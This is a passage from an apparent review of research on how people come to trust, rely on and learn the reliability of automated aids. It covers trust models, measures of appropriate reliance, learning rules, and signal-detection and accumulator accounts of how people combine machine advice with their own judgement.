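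The state labels are also less reliable for unconfident players. Williams and colleagues decided which states to call "high trust" partly by how often players in them used the assistant. Confident players used it 10% of the time in one state and 89% in the other, which supports the labels. Unconfident players used it 51% and 50% of the time, so their choices give almost no reason to call one state high trust and the other low.

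Even so, the simpler analysis of players' reports also shows that those high in both trust and self-confidence used the assistant often. This may be because players keep steering the penguin while they use the assistant, so being good with a mouse is no reason to refuse its help. In the pasteurisation plant, automatic control replaces the operator, so confidence in one's own skill is a reason to turn it off. If this is right, neither rule is true of people in general, and the rule that subtracts self-confidence from trust applies to machines that replace a person.

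Shared steering also makes it hard for players to tell whether poor performance is their own fault or the automation's. In the model, players with low trust and low self-confidence who had more collisions and took longer had at least a 98% probability of moving to high trust in the next round. Williams and colleagues infer that these players blamed themselves. The operator in Gao and Lee's model doesn't have this problem, because she learns the capability of whichever is in control, herself or the automation.

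### Drivers who differ

All these models apply one rule to everyone. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) fitted a separate model to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. Participants could switch the car's automation on and off along a route with several construction zones. They did not know that the automation drove flawlessly. At some intersections, they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident.

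The model has 12 parameters per driver. Trust changes each second according to

T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

where d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload follow equations of the same form. The automation is on if trust is above the driver's personal threshold, or perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one.

For six of the 16 drivers, only trust crossed its threshold and so accounted for changes in reliance. Only perceived risk did so for three, both trust and perceived risk for two, and both trust and workload for one. The remaining four drivers had no crossings. The model matched the recorded mode at least 80% of the time for 13 drivers, but two of these had a perfect score and no crossings, so they presumably never changed mode.

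In a construction zone, trust tends to fall and perceived risk tends to rise, and the model computes both from the same signal. A threshold on either could therefore produce the same switch, so the problem of mimicry arises again, and the switch alone is not enough to separate drivers who act on trust from drivers who act on perceived risk. Telling them apart would require a situation that changes one without the other, such as a foggy road on which the car has an excellent record.

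Jeevanandam and Jain tested their model on new data. For the seven drivers it described best, they fitted it to the first half of each drive and predicted the second. The predictions were right more than 80% of the time for four drivers, and for one of these the model predicted all three occasions on which the driver took over. For the other three drivers it was right 67%, 41% and 36% of the time, and the last two results are worse than chance. It is evidently possible to forecast some people's reliance from a few minutes of driving, but not yet everyone's.

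### The argument that trust causes reliance

A designer who wants to change reliance by changing trust needs more than a model that fits. The reasoning, which follows Lee and See's chain, goes like this:

1. People form beliefs about a machine from its behaviour, its display and its reputation.
2. Those beliefs raise or lower their trust in it.
3. With other things equal, higher trust makes people more inclined to rely on the machine.
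4. People act on that inclination unless something prevents them.
5. So changing trust will change reliance, except where something prevents it.

Few researchers would dispute the first premise, and the second is plausible, though its details are unsettled. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, report that their earlier work failed to replicate an influential 1996 finding by Muir and Moray, in which trust was based first on faith, then on dependability, and then on predictability.

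The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and a correlation between trust and use is weak evidence for that premise. A fault lowers an operator's trust, but it also lowers her estimate of what the machine can do. If that estimate directly determines both her trust rating and her choice to use the machine, the two will rise and fall together even if trust has no effect on her choice.

The usual statistical response is mediation analysis, in which researchers vary a machine's reliability, measure trust, and calculate how much of the effect on reliance passes through trust. Suppose a less reliable machine lowers trust by 20 points and use by 25 percentage points, and that among people with the same machine, each 10 points of trust goes with 10 percentage points of use. The analysis would attribute 20 of the 25 percentage points to trust. But the researchers randomized only the machines,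 not trust. If people who noticed more errors both trusted the machine less and used it less, the analysis could give the same result even if trust had no effect on use. A mediation result is therefore consistent with the third premise but does not establish it.

A better experiment would change people's trust without changing their beliefs about performance. Lee and See cite research similar to this, in which people more readily accepted software whose personality resembled their own. Assertive users liked being told they should "definitely" do something, while less assertive users preferred "perhaps". The wording didn't indicate how accurate the software was, so this suggests that attitudes can matter apart from estimates of reliability. The evidence would be more convincing if the researchers had also shown that users' estimates of the software's accuracy stayed the same.

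Using automation may also increase trust in it. In the penguin game, trust ratings were 29 points higher after rounds with the assistant on, after controlling for performance and self-confidence. Players chose whether to use the assistant before they rated their trust, so using it may have raised their ratings, but those who already trusted it may also have been more likely to switch it on.

### Whether to abandon trust

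Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues say that trust ratings and reliance generally correlate positively, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely. *Why the Trust in Autonomy Paradigm Should be Abandonned*, a short essay by someone who designed experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, concludes that researchers who want better performance should stop studying trust. The essay accepts that trust in machines exists but considers its level irrelevant to how well person and machine perform together. It cites operators who overused a system they said they didn't trust, and others who claimed full trust but hardly used the machine. It adds that trust in machines differs from trust between people, and that nobody can measure it in real time or deliberately control it.

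Lee and See's framework already allows for the mismatches between trust and reliance. The fourth premise and the phrase "other things equal" cover the officer who must use the autopilot and the driver who likes steering. But mismatches can't be evidence against the theory if any of them can be put down to some other factor. To avoid that, a researcher has to name the other factors in advance and measure them, as Lee and Moray did with self-confidence.

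Trust in machines could guide reliance even if it were different from trust between people, so the objection that the two differ is weaker than it sounds. There is also some evidence that they are similar. In a simulated process-control experiment, *The dynamics of trust* compared automated partners with human ones and found the same kind of relationship between trust and task allocation, though it was weaker for human partners. The hidden-state and driving models are attempts to measure trust in real time. They are far from accurate, but they do better than chance for many people.

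The essay proposes predicting and managing decisions directly instead. Its author's team built a driving task in which an algorithm predicted whether the driver would use an automated assistant and calculated whether that choice was best, given the conditions and the driver's skill. If it wasn't, a visual signal recommended the other choice. When participants followed the recommendation, joint performance rose and their workload fell.

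This is a promising way to help drivers, but they still have to decide whether to rely on the signal, which is itself an automated aid. The reported benefit concerns occasions when they did. To explain why they ignored it on other occasions, a researcher would need to know how much they trusted the signal and how confident they were in their own judgement, which are the quantities the essay proposes to drop.

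### Measuring appropriate reliance

Even if trust did cause reliance, more reliance is good only when the machine performs well enough to justify it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI systems and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether reliance is appropriate. A person may trust a system a lot just because its advice usually matches their own judgment.

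Ten of the 22 studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Another ten asked whether people could tell good advice from bad. In this approach, participants answer first, see the advice and then give a final answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The remaining two studies focused on whether the technology's influence on the final decision helped or harmed.

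Suppose Dana and Eli each disagree with an aid 40 times. For each of them, the aid is right 30 times and the person is right 10 times. Each changes their answer 24 times, and they report equal trust in the aid.

| | Changed when the aid was right | Changed when the aid was wrong | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 24 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 80% | 100% | 6 |
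| Eli | 16 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 53% | 20% | 22 |

Their trust and overall reliance are identical, but Eli makes almost four times as many mistakes. Lee and See described a related idea, the resolution of trust, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A single rating of the aid as a whole cannot measure resolution.

The newer measures still depend on knowing afterwards who was right. If nothing in the situation indicates when the aid is wrong, Eli does best to accept its answer every time they disagree. He would then make 10 mistakes instead of 22, but his relative self-reliance would fall from 20% to zero. A person can therefore score low even when relying on the aid sensibly.

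## How people learn how reliable a machine is

Eli would make fewer mistakes by always accepting the aid's answer, but he can't know that without some idea of how often the aid is right. Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of a machine's reliability matches its actual reliability. If an aid is right 70% of the time, someone who estimates 72% is well calibrated, but someone who estimates 95% is not.

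Telling people how accurate a machine is helps them judge its accuracy a little better. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received information about an AI's accuracy misjudged it by 13.8 percentage points on average, compared with 18.4 for those who didn't. The information made no meaningful difference to how far participants moved towards the AI's recommendations.

People also learn by watching a machine succeed and fail, though what they see can depend on how they use it, as with the hidden repair in Gao and Lee's model. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and an operator checks one answer in ten. Out of 100 answers, she will find about 2 of the 20 errors, and if she counts the unchecked answers as correct, she will estimate the aid's reliability at about 98%. Someone who never delegates to the aid may see neither its errors nor its successes, and so keep her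 initial opinion of it.

Low opinions are therefore harder to correct than high ones. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and new users start out as if they had seen it succeed four times and fail once. They stop using it if their estimate of its reliability falls below 60%. About 4 in 100 users will see it fail on both of their first two uses, which lowers their estimate to four successes in seven, or 57%, so they stop using it. If they see results only when they use the aid, their estimate will stay there. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a study that attributes some avoidance of algorithms to this kind of failure to learn rather than to an inherent mistrust of machines.

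Even people who see every answer may learn nothing if they don't find out which answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed consistently helpful assistants 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

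People without feedback can still notice whether an assistant agrees with them, but this helps them judge its reliability only if their own answers tend to be right. In a pretest of these questions, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. The experiment is therefore a hard case, and people may judge an assistant's reliability better on subjects they know well.

### Learning from remembered cases

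Instance-based learning theory assumes that people estimate reliability from their memories of similar cases, with no special mechanism for trust. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues applied it to reliance in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, using ACT-R, a general computer model of human thought and memory. Their model works in five steps.

People store each case in memory as a situation, a choice and an outcome. For example, a drone operator might remember that the data were 30 hours old, that she used the automated aid, and that it pointed the wrong way.

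**Activation.** Cases come to mind more easily if they are recent or frequent. The activation of case i is

Aᵢ = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d)) + noise

where tⱼ is the time since the jth occasion on which the person met the case, and d is the rate of decay, normally 0.5. Leaving out noise, a case met once, four trials ago, has an activation of ln(0.5), or −0.69. If the person also met it nine trials ago, its activation is ln(0.5 + 0.33), or −0.18.

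**Matching.** The model adjusts activation for how closely the case resembles the present situation:

Mᵢ = Aᵢ + Σ (mismatch penalty × similarity)

The sum runs over the features of the situation. Similarity is 0 for identical features and −1 for the most different ones, so a poor match lowers the score.

**Blending.** The model turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

Pᵢ = e^(Mᵢ/τ) / Σₖ e^(Mₖ/τ)

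A small τ concentrates the weight on the best-matching cases. The model then finds the value V that minimises Σ Pᵢ × Sim(V, vᵢ)², where vᵢ is the outcome of case i. For numbers on a linear scale, this is simply the weighted average:

V = Σ Pᵢvᵢ

If successes count as 1 and failures as 0, V is the estimated reliability of the machine in this situation.

The model calculates an expected outcome for each option, chooses the option with the best one, and stores the result as a new case. It learns how the machine performed only if it used the machine.

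### Searching from a drone

Blaha and colleagues compared the model with 16 people who searched aerial images for a target, each completing 572 trials. On every trial, they chose between two sources of help. An automated assistant immediately showed an arrow, which pointed to the target 70% of the time. A human "Commander" was always right but took five seconds.

The screen showed the age of the data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The assistant failed if the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor, so participants who saw both facts could in principle learn exactly when to avoid it. The model started with three made-up cases, such as fresh data from three sensors leading to a three-second search, and chose whichever source had the lower expected search time.

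*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) reports the model's results in more detail. When the screen showed both facts, the assistant would have worked on 82% of the trials on which the model chose it, and would have failed on 81% of those on which the model chose the Commander. Human choices were about as accurate. When the screen showed only one fact, the 81% fell to 48% for the model, while people did better. Blaha and colleagues suggest that people used what they had learned in other conditions, which the model could not do.

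After each condition, participants rated the assistant's reliability:

| Information on screen | People's average rating | Model's estimate | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% | 70% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% | 70% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% | 70% |

The model matches the data well, especially given that Lebiere and colleagues left its memory parameters at their standard values. But they developed the model using these data, so the match is not a prediction.

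Both people and the model overestimated the assistant's reliability, perhaps because of selective feedback. They got feedback only when they chose the assistant, and they tended to choose it when it was likely to work. Someone who used it at the right times would have seen it succeed about 80% of the time, which is close to the ratings with both facts on screen. Simply counting successes and failures would also give about 80%, so these ratings are not evidence that people weight recent cases more heavily.

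### Counting successes and failures

A simple Bayesian learner counts. The learner starts with a prior belief, which works like a number of imagined past successes and failures, and adds each new outcome to the total:

Estimate = (prior successes + new successes) / (all prior and new outcomes)

With a prior equivalent to 8 successes and 2 failures, the estimated reliability is 8/10, or .80. After three failures in a row, it is 8/13, or .62. Every outcome has the same weight, however long ago it happened.

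Other learners, such as the delta rule, give recent outcomes more weight. The delta rule works like Gao and Lee's rule for beliefs about a visible machine, except that it moves the estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure).

The table compares Bayesian counting, a delta rule with α = 0.2, and a simplified version of blended memory. The blended-memory learner has seen ten outcomes, of which the third and fifth most recent were failures, and it weights an outcome from t trials ago by 1/√t.

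| Learner | Before | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian counting | .80 | .73 | .67 | .62 |
| Blended memories | .80 | .64 | .55 | .48 |
| Delta rule | .80 | .64 | .51 | .41 |

A steep fall doesn't rule out Bayesian counting, because the learner may have had a weak prior. A Bayesian who starts from 4 successes and 1 failure lowers their estimate from .80 to .50 after three failures, almost as low as the memory learner's.

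The order of events distinguishes the learners more clearly. Suppose each learner in the table sees three failures and three successes. The Bayesian learner finishes at .69 in either order. The memory learner finishes at .70 if the successes come last and .56 if the failures do, and the delta-rule learner finishes at .70 and .46 respectively.

### One AI, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's beliefs with the Bayesian rule. Its 240 participants did ten trials of each of three tasks, in varying order, with what appeared to be the same AI. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They saw the AI's answer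 and the correct one either way, which removed the problem of selective feedback. They then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

The Bayesian rule depends on how strong each person's prior is, so before each task participants estimated the AI's accuracy and said what their estimate would be after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. If someone's estimate is 80% and would rise to 82% after a correct answer or fall to 73% after a wrong one, their prior has as much weight as about ten observed answers.

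On average, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. A wrong answer that should have lowered an estimate from 80% to 73% would typically have lowered it to about 76%.

Participants also seemed to carry beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues call this a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. But some carry-over is reasonable, since an AI that is good at one task may well be good at another, and participants had no way of knowing that this AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the next.

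Much of this association may come from optimists giving high ratings throughout. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the association shrank to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer statistically significant. This estimate is probably too low, because it rests on only two changes of task per person, and people who happen to start the second task with a high rating also tend to end it with one.

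The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task is better evidence, because the experimenters randomized the task order. Each 10 points of accuracy raised people's opening rating in the next task by about 0.9 points. Having just done the image task rather than the grammar task therefore raised that rating by about 5 points. Carry-over seems real, but smaller than the headline figure.

Beliefs also predicted delegation. For a person with a 50% chance of delegating, the chance would be about 55% if their belief in the AI were 10 points higher and their self-confidence were unchanged, and about 46% if their self-confidence were 10 points higher and their belief were unchanged. These effects are opposite and similar in size, which is roughly what the rule that subtracts self-confidence from trust predicts when a machine answers in a person's place.

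### Many reports do not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data behind the finding that people update half as much as they should. It found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback, and that those that did change moved by about 95% of the Bayesian step on average. The earlier finding therefore does not mean that everyone makes small adjustments.

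This doesn't show that people are good Bayesians who sometimes fail to pay attention. Leaving out the unchanged reports makes the average change look larger. Some people may also have changed their belief slightly without bothering to enter a new report. Still, people whose reports never changed were no better calibrated at the end of a task than at the start, with an average error of about 30 points. The average error of the others fell from about 31 points to 21.

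Biswas and colleagues also fitted 18 models to each person's reports in each task. A model with no updating fitted best for 36% of the 656 sequences they could classify. On artificial data generated by seven of the models, the fitting procedure identified the correct model 60% of the time when the data came from the no-updating model, but only 4% to 16% of the time when the data came from any of four others. Ten trials are therefore too few to determine how a particular person learns.

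### Putting the accounts to the test

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each of 120 to 160 classifications, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning.

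The best model overall was a delta rule with two learning rates. In this model, a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate of the machine's reliability, and reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one. For one group, the average learning rates were .03 and .38, and the average threshold was .35. With these values, if both estimates start at .80, one failure lowers the slow one to .78 and the fast one to .50, so the person reports .78. A second failure lowers them to .75 and .31. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person reports .31.

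This model had the best score in seven of the eight conditions, after a penalty for its extra parameters. Bayesian counting did badly because recent outcomes strongly affected the students' estimates. Among the 83% of students whose data clearly favoured one model, Bayesian counting was the best model for between 0% and 9%, depending on the condition.

Giving recent evidence more weight makes sense when a machine's reliability can change, and a Bayesian who expected changes would do the same. Strickland and colleagues therefore have strong evidence against simple counting, but not against every Bayesian account. One model that fit some students well uses Bayesian tests to check whether reliability has changed and, if they indicate a change, discards all evidence from before it.

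However, the students adjusted their estimates too much. The two-speed rule also fit best in the condition where reliability stayed at 75%. The experimenters had fixed the number of correct answers in each block, so after a success the aid was slightly less likely to be right the next time, yet the students' estimates rose.

A single fixed learning rate can explain why people reacted too strongly here and too weakly in the three-task experiment. A Bayesian whose prior has the weight of ten outcomes moves their estimate 1/11 of the way towards the first new outcome and 1/110 of the way towards the hundredth. Someone who always moves 4.5% of the way reacts half as much as the Bayesian to the first outcome and five times as much to the hundredth.

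Strickland and colleagues did not test the full instance-based model. Their memory models used a single past experience, the average of all past experiences, or what had followed similar runs of outcomes. The drone model instead blends many cases according to their activation. They point out that a memory model which averages many recency-weighted samples is nearly equivalent to a delta rule. The delta rule's success is therefore evidence against simple counting but not against blended memory.

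A pause could distinguish the memory learner from the delta rule. In the activation equation, a long break almost erases the difference between an event one trial ago and one ten trials ago. After a break as long as 100 trials, the memory learner's estimate in the earlier example would recover from .48 to .61 without any new evidence, while the delta rule's would stay at .41. Neither the drone study nor the comparison of models used breaks to test this prediction.

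None of these rules, as stated, treats machines differently from people with the same record. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. But Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of outcomes, and beliefs responded most strongly to past success when the forecaster was supposedly human. Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, examined 221,000 decisions about insulin doses. Patients used an algorithm less after it made mistakes, but this drop was smaller than the increase in use after their own mistakes. Modelers could allow for such differences by giving each source its own prior or learning rate, but they would then need to explain why those values differ.

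The comparison by Strickland and colleagues also concerns stated estimates, not reliance. When people learn only from the machines they choose to use, early failures may do lasting harm even if recent events carry more weight. Lebiere and colleagues simulated this by lowering the drone assistant's reliability from 70% to about 63%. When the model was given only the age of the data, it chose the Commander 40% of the time if the extra failures were scattered and 49% if they all came in the first third of the trials. Concentrating them in the middle third had about the same effect as scattering them.

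Lebiere and colleagues attribute the effect to a lack of established trust at the start. Selective feedback could add to it, because a model that switches to the Commander no longer receives evidence that the assistant has improved. An experimenter could test this by giving all participants the same early failures but showing only half the participants how the assistant would have done whenever they chose the Commander. If selective feedback contributes to the effect, that half should return to the assistant sooner.

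## Combining a machine's advice with one's own judgement

A person who knows how often a machine is right must still decide what to do when it contradicts their own eyes. Suppose an aid that is right 90% of the time reports a conflict between two aircraft that look safe to the air traffic controller. If she always follows the aid, she will be exactly as accurate as it is, and she might as well hand over the task. If she always ignores it, she wastes the advice. She can be more accurate than the aid or her own judgement alone if she combines the two well.

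### How far advice should move a judgement

Signal detection theory describes how people choose between two possibilities when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when an air traffic controller judges whether a pair of aircraft is in conflict or safe. It treats the controller's impression of danger as a number. Conflicts usually produce higher numbers than safe pairs, but the two ranges overlap. The controller reports a conflict when the number is above a cut-off called the criterion.

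Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from conflicts and from safe pairs, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The position of the criterion, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of conflicts she reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of safe pairs she reports as conflicts):

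d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A negative c means she reports conflicts readily, and a positive c means she is reluctant to report them.

Suppose the controller's d′ is 2, half of all pairs are conflicts, and both kinds of error are equally costly. The average impression is then +1 for conflicts and −1 for safe pairs. Her best criterion is 0, which makes her right about 84% of the time.

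Now she gets an aid that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of pair, and whose errors are unrelated to hers. When it reports a conflict, the odds of a conflict are 9 to 1 before she has looked. She should overrule it only if her impression is more than nine times as likely to come from a safe pair as from a conflict. An impression of x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a conflict, so she should overrule the aid when x is below −ln(9)/2, or −1.10. When the aid reports a safe pair, her criterion should move to +1.10. For an aid with reliability r,

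Ideal shift = ln(r / (1 − r)) / d′

Accuracy = r × Φ(d′/2 + shift) + (1 − r) × Φ(d′/2 − shift)

where Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve below x. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives a more general version with separate hit and false-alarm rates for the aid.

| Shift towards the advice | Accuracy when the aid is right | Accuracy when the aid is wrong | Overall accuracy |
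|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the aid) | .84 | .84 | .84 |
| 0.5 | .93 | .69 | .91 |
| 1.10 (ideal) | .98 | .46 | .93 |
| Unlimited (always obeys) | 1.00 | 0 | .90 |

In 1,000 decisions, a controller who always obeys makes 100 errors and an ideal one makes 70. One who shifts by 0.5 makes 91, which is less than a third of the possible improvement over always obeying. The ideal controller also accepts more than half of the aid's wrong advice. This is not misuse, because any other criterion would cause more errors overall.

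The calculation depends on the aid's errors being independent of the controller's. If the aid tends to fail on the same ambiguous pairs that confuse the controller, she is less likely to catch its mistakes by checking the pairs herself.

### People who would have done better to obey

Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that people shift their criterion according to an aid's advice. Later experiments found that people shifted it in the right direction, but too little. But any strategy that makes people agree with an aid more often will look like a shift in criterion, so an apparent shift is weak evidence of which strategy they are using.

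*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) therefore compared people's performance with seven strategies. Across three experiments, 113 participants imagined they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral. Each sample was an image of blue and orange dots, and participants judged which colour was more common. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its answer just before the image appeared. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

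The aid raised their accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. They would have done better to copy it every time.

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Combine the strength of both sources' evidence, giving more weight to the better source | +1.00 |
| Combine the strength of both sources' evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if person and aid both judge it blue | +0.46 |
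| Leave every decision to whichever is more accurate | +0.29 |
| When they disagree, defer to the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number. Using this number well would have allowed participants to beat even the ideal shift. But participants in these experiments improved no more than those in the experiment where the aid only named a colour. Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference.

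Probability matching, which means deferring to the aid as often as the aid is correct (here, 93% of the time), came closest to the observed sensitivity. But it matched the observed criterion badly. Someone who followed it would be right on only about 6% of the trials where the aid was wrong, whereas the criteria that Bartlett and McCarley estimated imply that participants were right on roughly two-thirds of them. Probability matching is therefore useful for predicting how much an aid will help, but it is a poor account of how people use the aid.

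Bartlett and McCarley then let some strategies vary from person to person, and two of these did about equally well. In one, participants shift their criterion too little. This strategy scored 2,375 on a measure similar to the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. In the other, which scored 2,374, participants settle disagreements with the machine by deferring at random, each at their own fixed rate. Leaving decisions to whichever was more accurate, the person or the machine, scored 2,652.

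Bartlett and McCarley prefer the sluggish shift to random deferral. Random deferral fit best when participants' deferral rates were spread evenly from never to always, and Bartlett and McCarley think it unlikely that people share no common tendency. They also note that people are known to adjust their criteria too little when base rates or payoffs change, even with no machine involved. These are reasonable grounds for a preference, but neither account fit participants' choices better than the other.

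Participants shifted their criteria by about 0.57 on average, when the ideal shift was 1.19. A shift of 0.57 would have been ideal for someone who believed the aid was right about 78% of the time, or who trusted the stated 93% but thought their own unaided accuracy was about 99%. Participants may therefore have combined the evidence properly but started from a mistaken estimate. Asking them to estimate both accuracies would help show whether they failed to learn the accuracies or failed to combine the evidence properly.

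*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested the two surviving accounts on easier and harder versions of a task in which people judged numerical readings. The best model was a mixture in which a person chooses at random on each trial between shifting the criterion and deferring to the aid. A mixture can fit data from either strategy alone, so its success would be more convincing if it also predicted new data. Still, the result suggests that the two accounts had tied because people were using both strategies.

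Sluggishness does the most harm when the advice is most useful. The following table shows the results for a controller with a d′ of 2 who shifts the criterion by 0.5 regardless of the aid's reliability.

| Aid's reliability | Ideal shift | Accuracy with the ideal shift | Accuracy with a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | .85 | .84 |
| 75% | 0.55 | .87 | .87 |
| 90% | 1.10 | .93 | .91 |
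| 99% | 2.30 | .99 | .93 |

A harder task has a similar effect. If her d′ is only 1, the ideal shift with the 90% aid doubles to 2.20. A shift of 0.5 then gives an accuracy of .81, compared with .90 with the ideal shift.

Real users may adjust their judgements somewhat more for better aids, but apparently not enough. *Leaving money on the table* reports an experiment with 127 people that varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance with the aid was furthest from ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Improving an aid's reliability from 90% to 99% may therefore improve users' performance much less than the gain in reliability suggests.

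### A race between two answers

Signal detection theory leaves out time. An evidence accumulation model predicts both which answer a person gives and how long they take. The one that researchers have used most for automated advice is the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each possible answer has its own running total of evidence. On every trial:

1. Each total starts at a random level between zero and a fixed maximum.
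2. It rises in a straight line, at a rate drawn at random from a normal distribution. The average rate is usually higher for the correct answer.
3. The first total to reach its threshold determines the answer.

The decision time is the distance from start to threshold divided by the rate. The model adds a constant for seeing the display and pressing the key.

Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, explain why the separate quantities matter. The rates reflect how clear the information is and how much attention the person gives it. The thresholds reflect caution, because a higher threshold makes decisions slower but less vulnerable to misleading evidence. A controller who makes errors because the display is unclear needs a better display, whereas one who makes just as many errors because she answers too hastily needs training. Researchers can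 distinguish these cases by the pattern of response times, but not by error rates alone.

Advice could affect the race by speeding up the total for the recommended answer (excitation) or by slowing down the total for the other answer (inhibition). *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* explains that the totals in this model do not affect each other while they rise. Any inhibition therefore has to come from the advice or from what the person sees.

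A simplified example shows how to tell excitation from inhibition. Suppose two aircraft really are in conflict, and each total has to rise by 3 units. Without advice, the totals rise at average rates of 1.5 units per second for "conflict" and 1.2 for "safe". Suppose also that advice changes a rate by 0.3 units per second.

| Advice | Time for "conflict" (correct) | Time for "safe" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
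| None | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Correct, excitation | 1.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Correct, inhibition | 2.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Wrong, excitation | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Wrong, inhibition | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |

These times assume average rates, but rates vary, so the answer that is slower on average sometimes wins. Under either mechanism, correct advice widens the gap between the two answers, making errors rarer, while wrong advice closes it, leaving the person with an even chance of being right. Only excitation makes people faster when the advice is correct. Inhibition instead makes them slower to reach the correct answer when the advice is wrong.

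### Advice that slows the other answer

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) reports this test with simulated air traffic. The researchers analysed data from 24 people, mostly students, who each made 2,400 decisions over two days. On each trial, two aircraft flew at the same altitude towards a crossing point, and the participant had eight seconds to judge whether they would pass within five nautical miles of each other. Half the decisions were manual. For the other half, an aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside the aircraft and was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in ten. The researchers matched manual trials to the trials on which the aid failed, so that the aircraft were equally hard to judge.

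| | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy on matched manual trials | Time for correct answers with the aid | Time on matched manual trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | .94 | .89 | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | .73 | .89 | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

As inhibition predicts, correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice slowed their correct answers by almost half a second.

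The fitted model was consistent with this. It contained some excitation, but the estimates of inhibition were much larger, at 10 to 13 times their uncertainty, compared with 2 to 3 times for excitation. In simulations from the model, inhibition produced most of the benefit of correct advice and most of the harm from wrong advice. Thresholds hardly changed when people had the aid.

Strickland and colleagues argue that inhibition lets people benefit from advice without depending on it entirely. Strong excitation could push the recommended answer over its threshold before the person had looked at the aircraft. Inhibition only holds back the answer the advice opposes, so some evidence from the aircraft still has to push the recommended answer forward.

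This protects against answering without looking, but not against accepting wrong advice. If wrong advice slows the correct answer enough, the person will choose the wrong answer even after looking. Participants whose accuracy rose most with correct advice also tended to lose the most accuracy when the advice was wrong (r = .79).

The payment scheme gave participants a strong reason not to always follow the aid's advice. Wrongly accepting its advice counted nine times as heavily as any other error. Participants did not know the exact figure, but the instructions warned them that this error would be penalised substantially more than wrongly rejecting good advice. In a block of 600 decisions, someone who always followed the advice would have gained 540 points from correct answers and lost 540 from the 60 errors, earning nothing.

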